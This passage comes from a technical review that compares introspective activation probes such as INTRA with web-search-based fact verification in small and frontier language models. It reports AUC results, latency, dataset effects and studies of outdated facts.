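2. A simple classifier turns that average into a probability for the layer, *p* = σ(**W**·**h**), where **W** is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
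3. It puts the probabilities from the middle layers on a common scale and adds them up, using another set of learned weights.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the middle layers are 11 to 22. Reading only layer 16 instead of several layers lowered the average AUC from 0.777 to 0.744.

Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small models. The datasets included claims from fact-checking organisations, statements built from templates, and claims written by several language models. In the main alternative to INTRA, the same small model read the top five Google snippets and then judged each claim in words. The table gives the average AUC.

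| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated judgement, no search | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| Stated judgement with search snippets | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | – | – | – | 0.840 |

INTRA matched the method with search only on Llama, but it took 56 milliseconds per claim instead of 950. For a task that needs millions of verdicts, such as reinforcement learning, that speed could easily justify losing four points of AUC.

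The tie on Llama depends on one dataset, PopQA. INTRA was trained on PopQA claims and did far better than search when tested on other PopQA claims. The table shows the detailed Llama results.

| Claims | Stated, no search | Stated, with search | INTRA | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.893 | 0.847 |
| AVeriTeC (real claims) | 0.629 | 0.744 | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| X-Fact (real claims in 25 languages) | 0.519 | 0.733 | 0.571 | 0.628 |
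| Average of the other six | 0.807 | 0.798 | 0.810 | 0.886 |

Without PopQA, search leads INTRA on Llama by 0.783 to 0.762. Excluding PopQA widens search's lead across all three models from about four points to about six. People who already have labelled examples of the claims they want to check may get results closer to those on PopQA, but INTRA's scores on unfamiliar claims are a better guide for everyone else.

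Search helped Llama only on the two sets of claims from fact-checkers, where it helped a lot. These are the kind of claims people most want to check, but search may have helped more here than it would on unchecked claims, because fact-checkers had already written about them and Google could have returned the published verdicts. Refusals also complicate the comparison on X-Fact, where Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the stated method without search refused, or did something similar, on up to 58% of non-English claims.

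This study also tests something slightly different from introspection. Llama wrote the claims in only two of the nine datasets, and the other two small models wrote none. In most cases, then, INTRA used one model's activations to judge a claim from another source, which makes it an external verifier without retrieval by the definition used here. It needs access to the checking model's activations, but it could check text from a model whose internals are closed.

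### Is a larger model better than a search?

GPT-4.1 without search results beat Llama with search on eight of the nine datasets. Switching from Llama to GPT-4.1 raised the average AUC by nine points, compared with three points from giving Llama search results.

But this compares a large model without search to a small one that had only five snippets to read. It leaves out GPT-4.1 with search. Small models may also be bad at using what they retrieve, since Llama gained nothing from search on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. A larger model might have gained more from the same snippets, or gained less because it already knew more of the answers. X-Fact, the only one of the nine datasets where Llama with search did better, suggests that large models can still benefit from search. GPT-4.1 scored 0.628 on it without search, about ten points below Llama.

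Increasing a model's size helps least when a fact has changed since its training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, including the new chief executive of PayPal and footballers' latest clubs. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 questions about them. When the researchers gave Luna and six configurations of open models access to saved search results, accuracy at checking claims rose by 27 to 42 points. An introspective method might detect that a fact is the kind that changes, but a model's activations can't contain information the model has never received.

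### Frontier models with live search

No published test from 2026 appears to compare introspective methods with live web search on a frontier model's own output. The closest studies did not include an introspective method. Fan and colleagues tested frontier models and used web search to grade their answers, while Walters and colleagues tested Luna with live search.

One obstacle to comparing the two approaches is limited access to models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* notes that the provider of the Astra model doesn't return token probabilities, and outsiders can't read the activations of closed models either. Researchers could still test sampling consistency and stated confidence, which need only ordinary access. They could also compare probes on the best open models with a frontier model that uses live search. The companies that build frontier models could run the full comparison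 on their own systems.

Live search would be an imperfect alternative to introspective methods. In August 2026, when asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. When it used live search, Luna answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time. In the tests with saved results, Walters and colleagues found outdated answers in 6.4% of cases where a model opened no page, compared with 1.3% where it opened a page and cited it.

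A verifier can do much better when it has the right page. In a test on 50 claims about sport, Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 outdated ones when it had to choose pages from the search results. When the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page in its prompt, it accepted none.

Introspection may also be useful inside the verifier. Walters and colleagues examined a small model, qwen3-8b, when it read a page naming a footballer's new club but still answered with the old one. In the upper layers, the new club at first ranked above the old one, but it fell below it in the final layers. A probe on those layers might detect that the verifier is about to give an answer that contradicts its evidence, though nobody seems to have tested one for this purpose.
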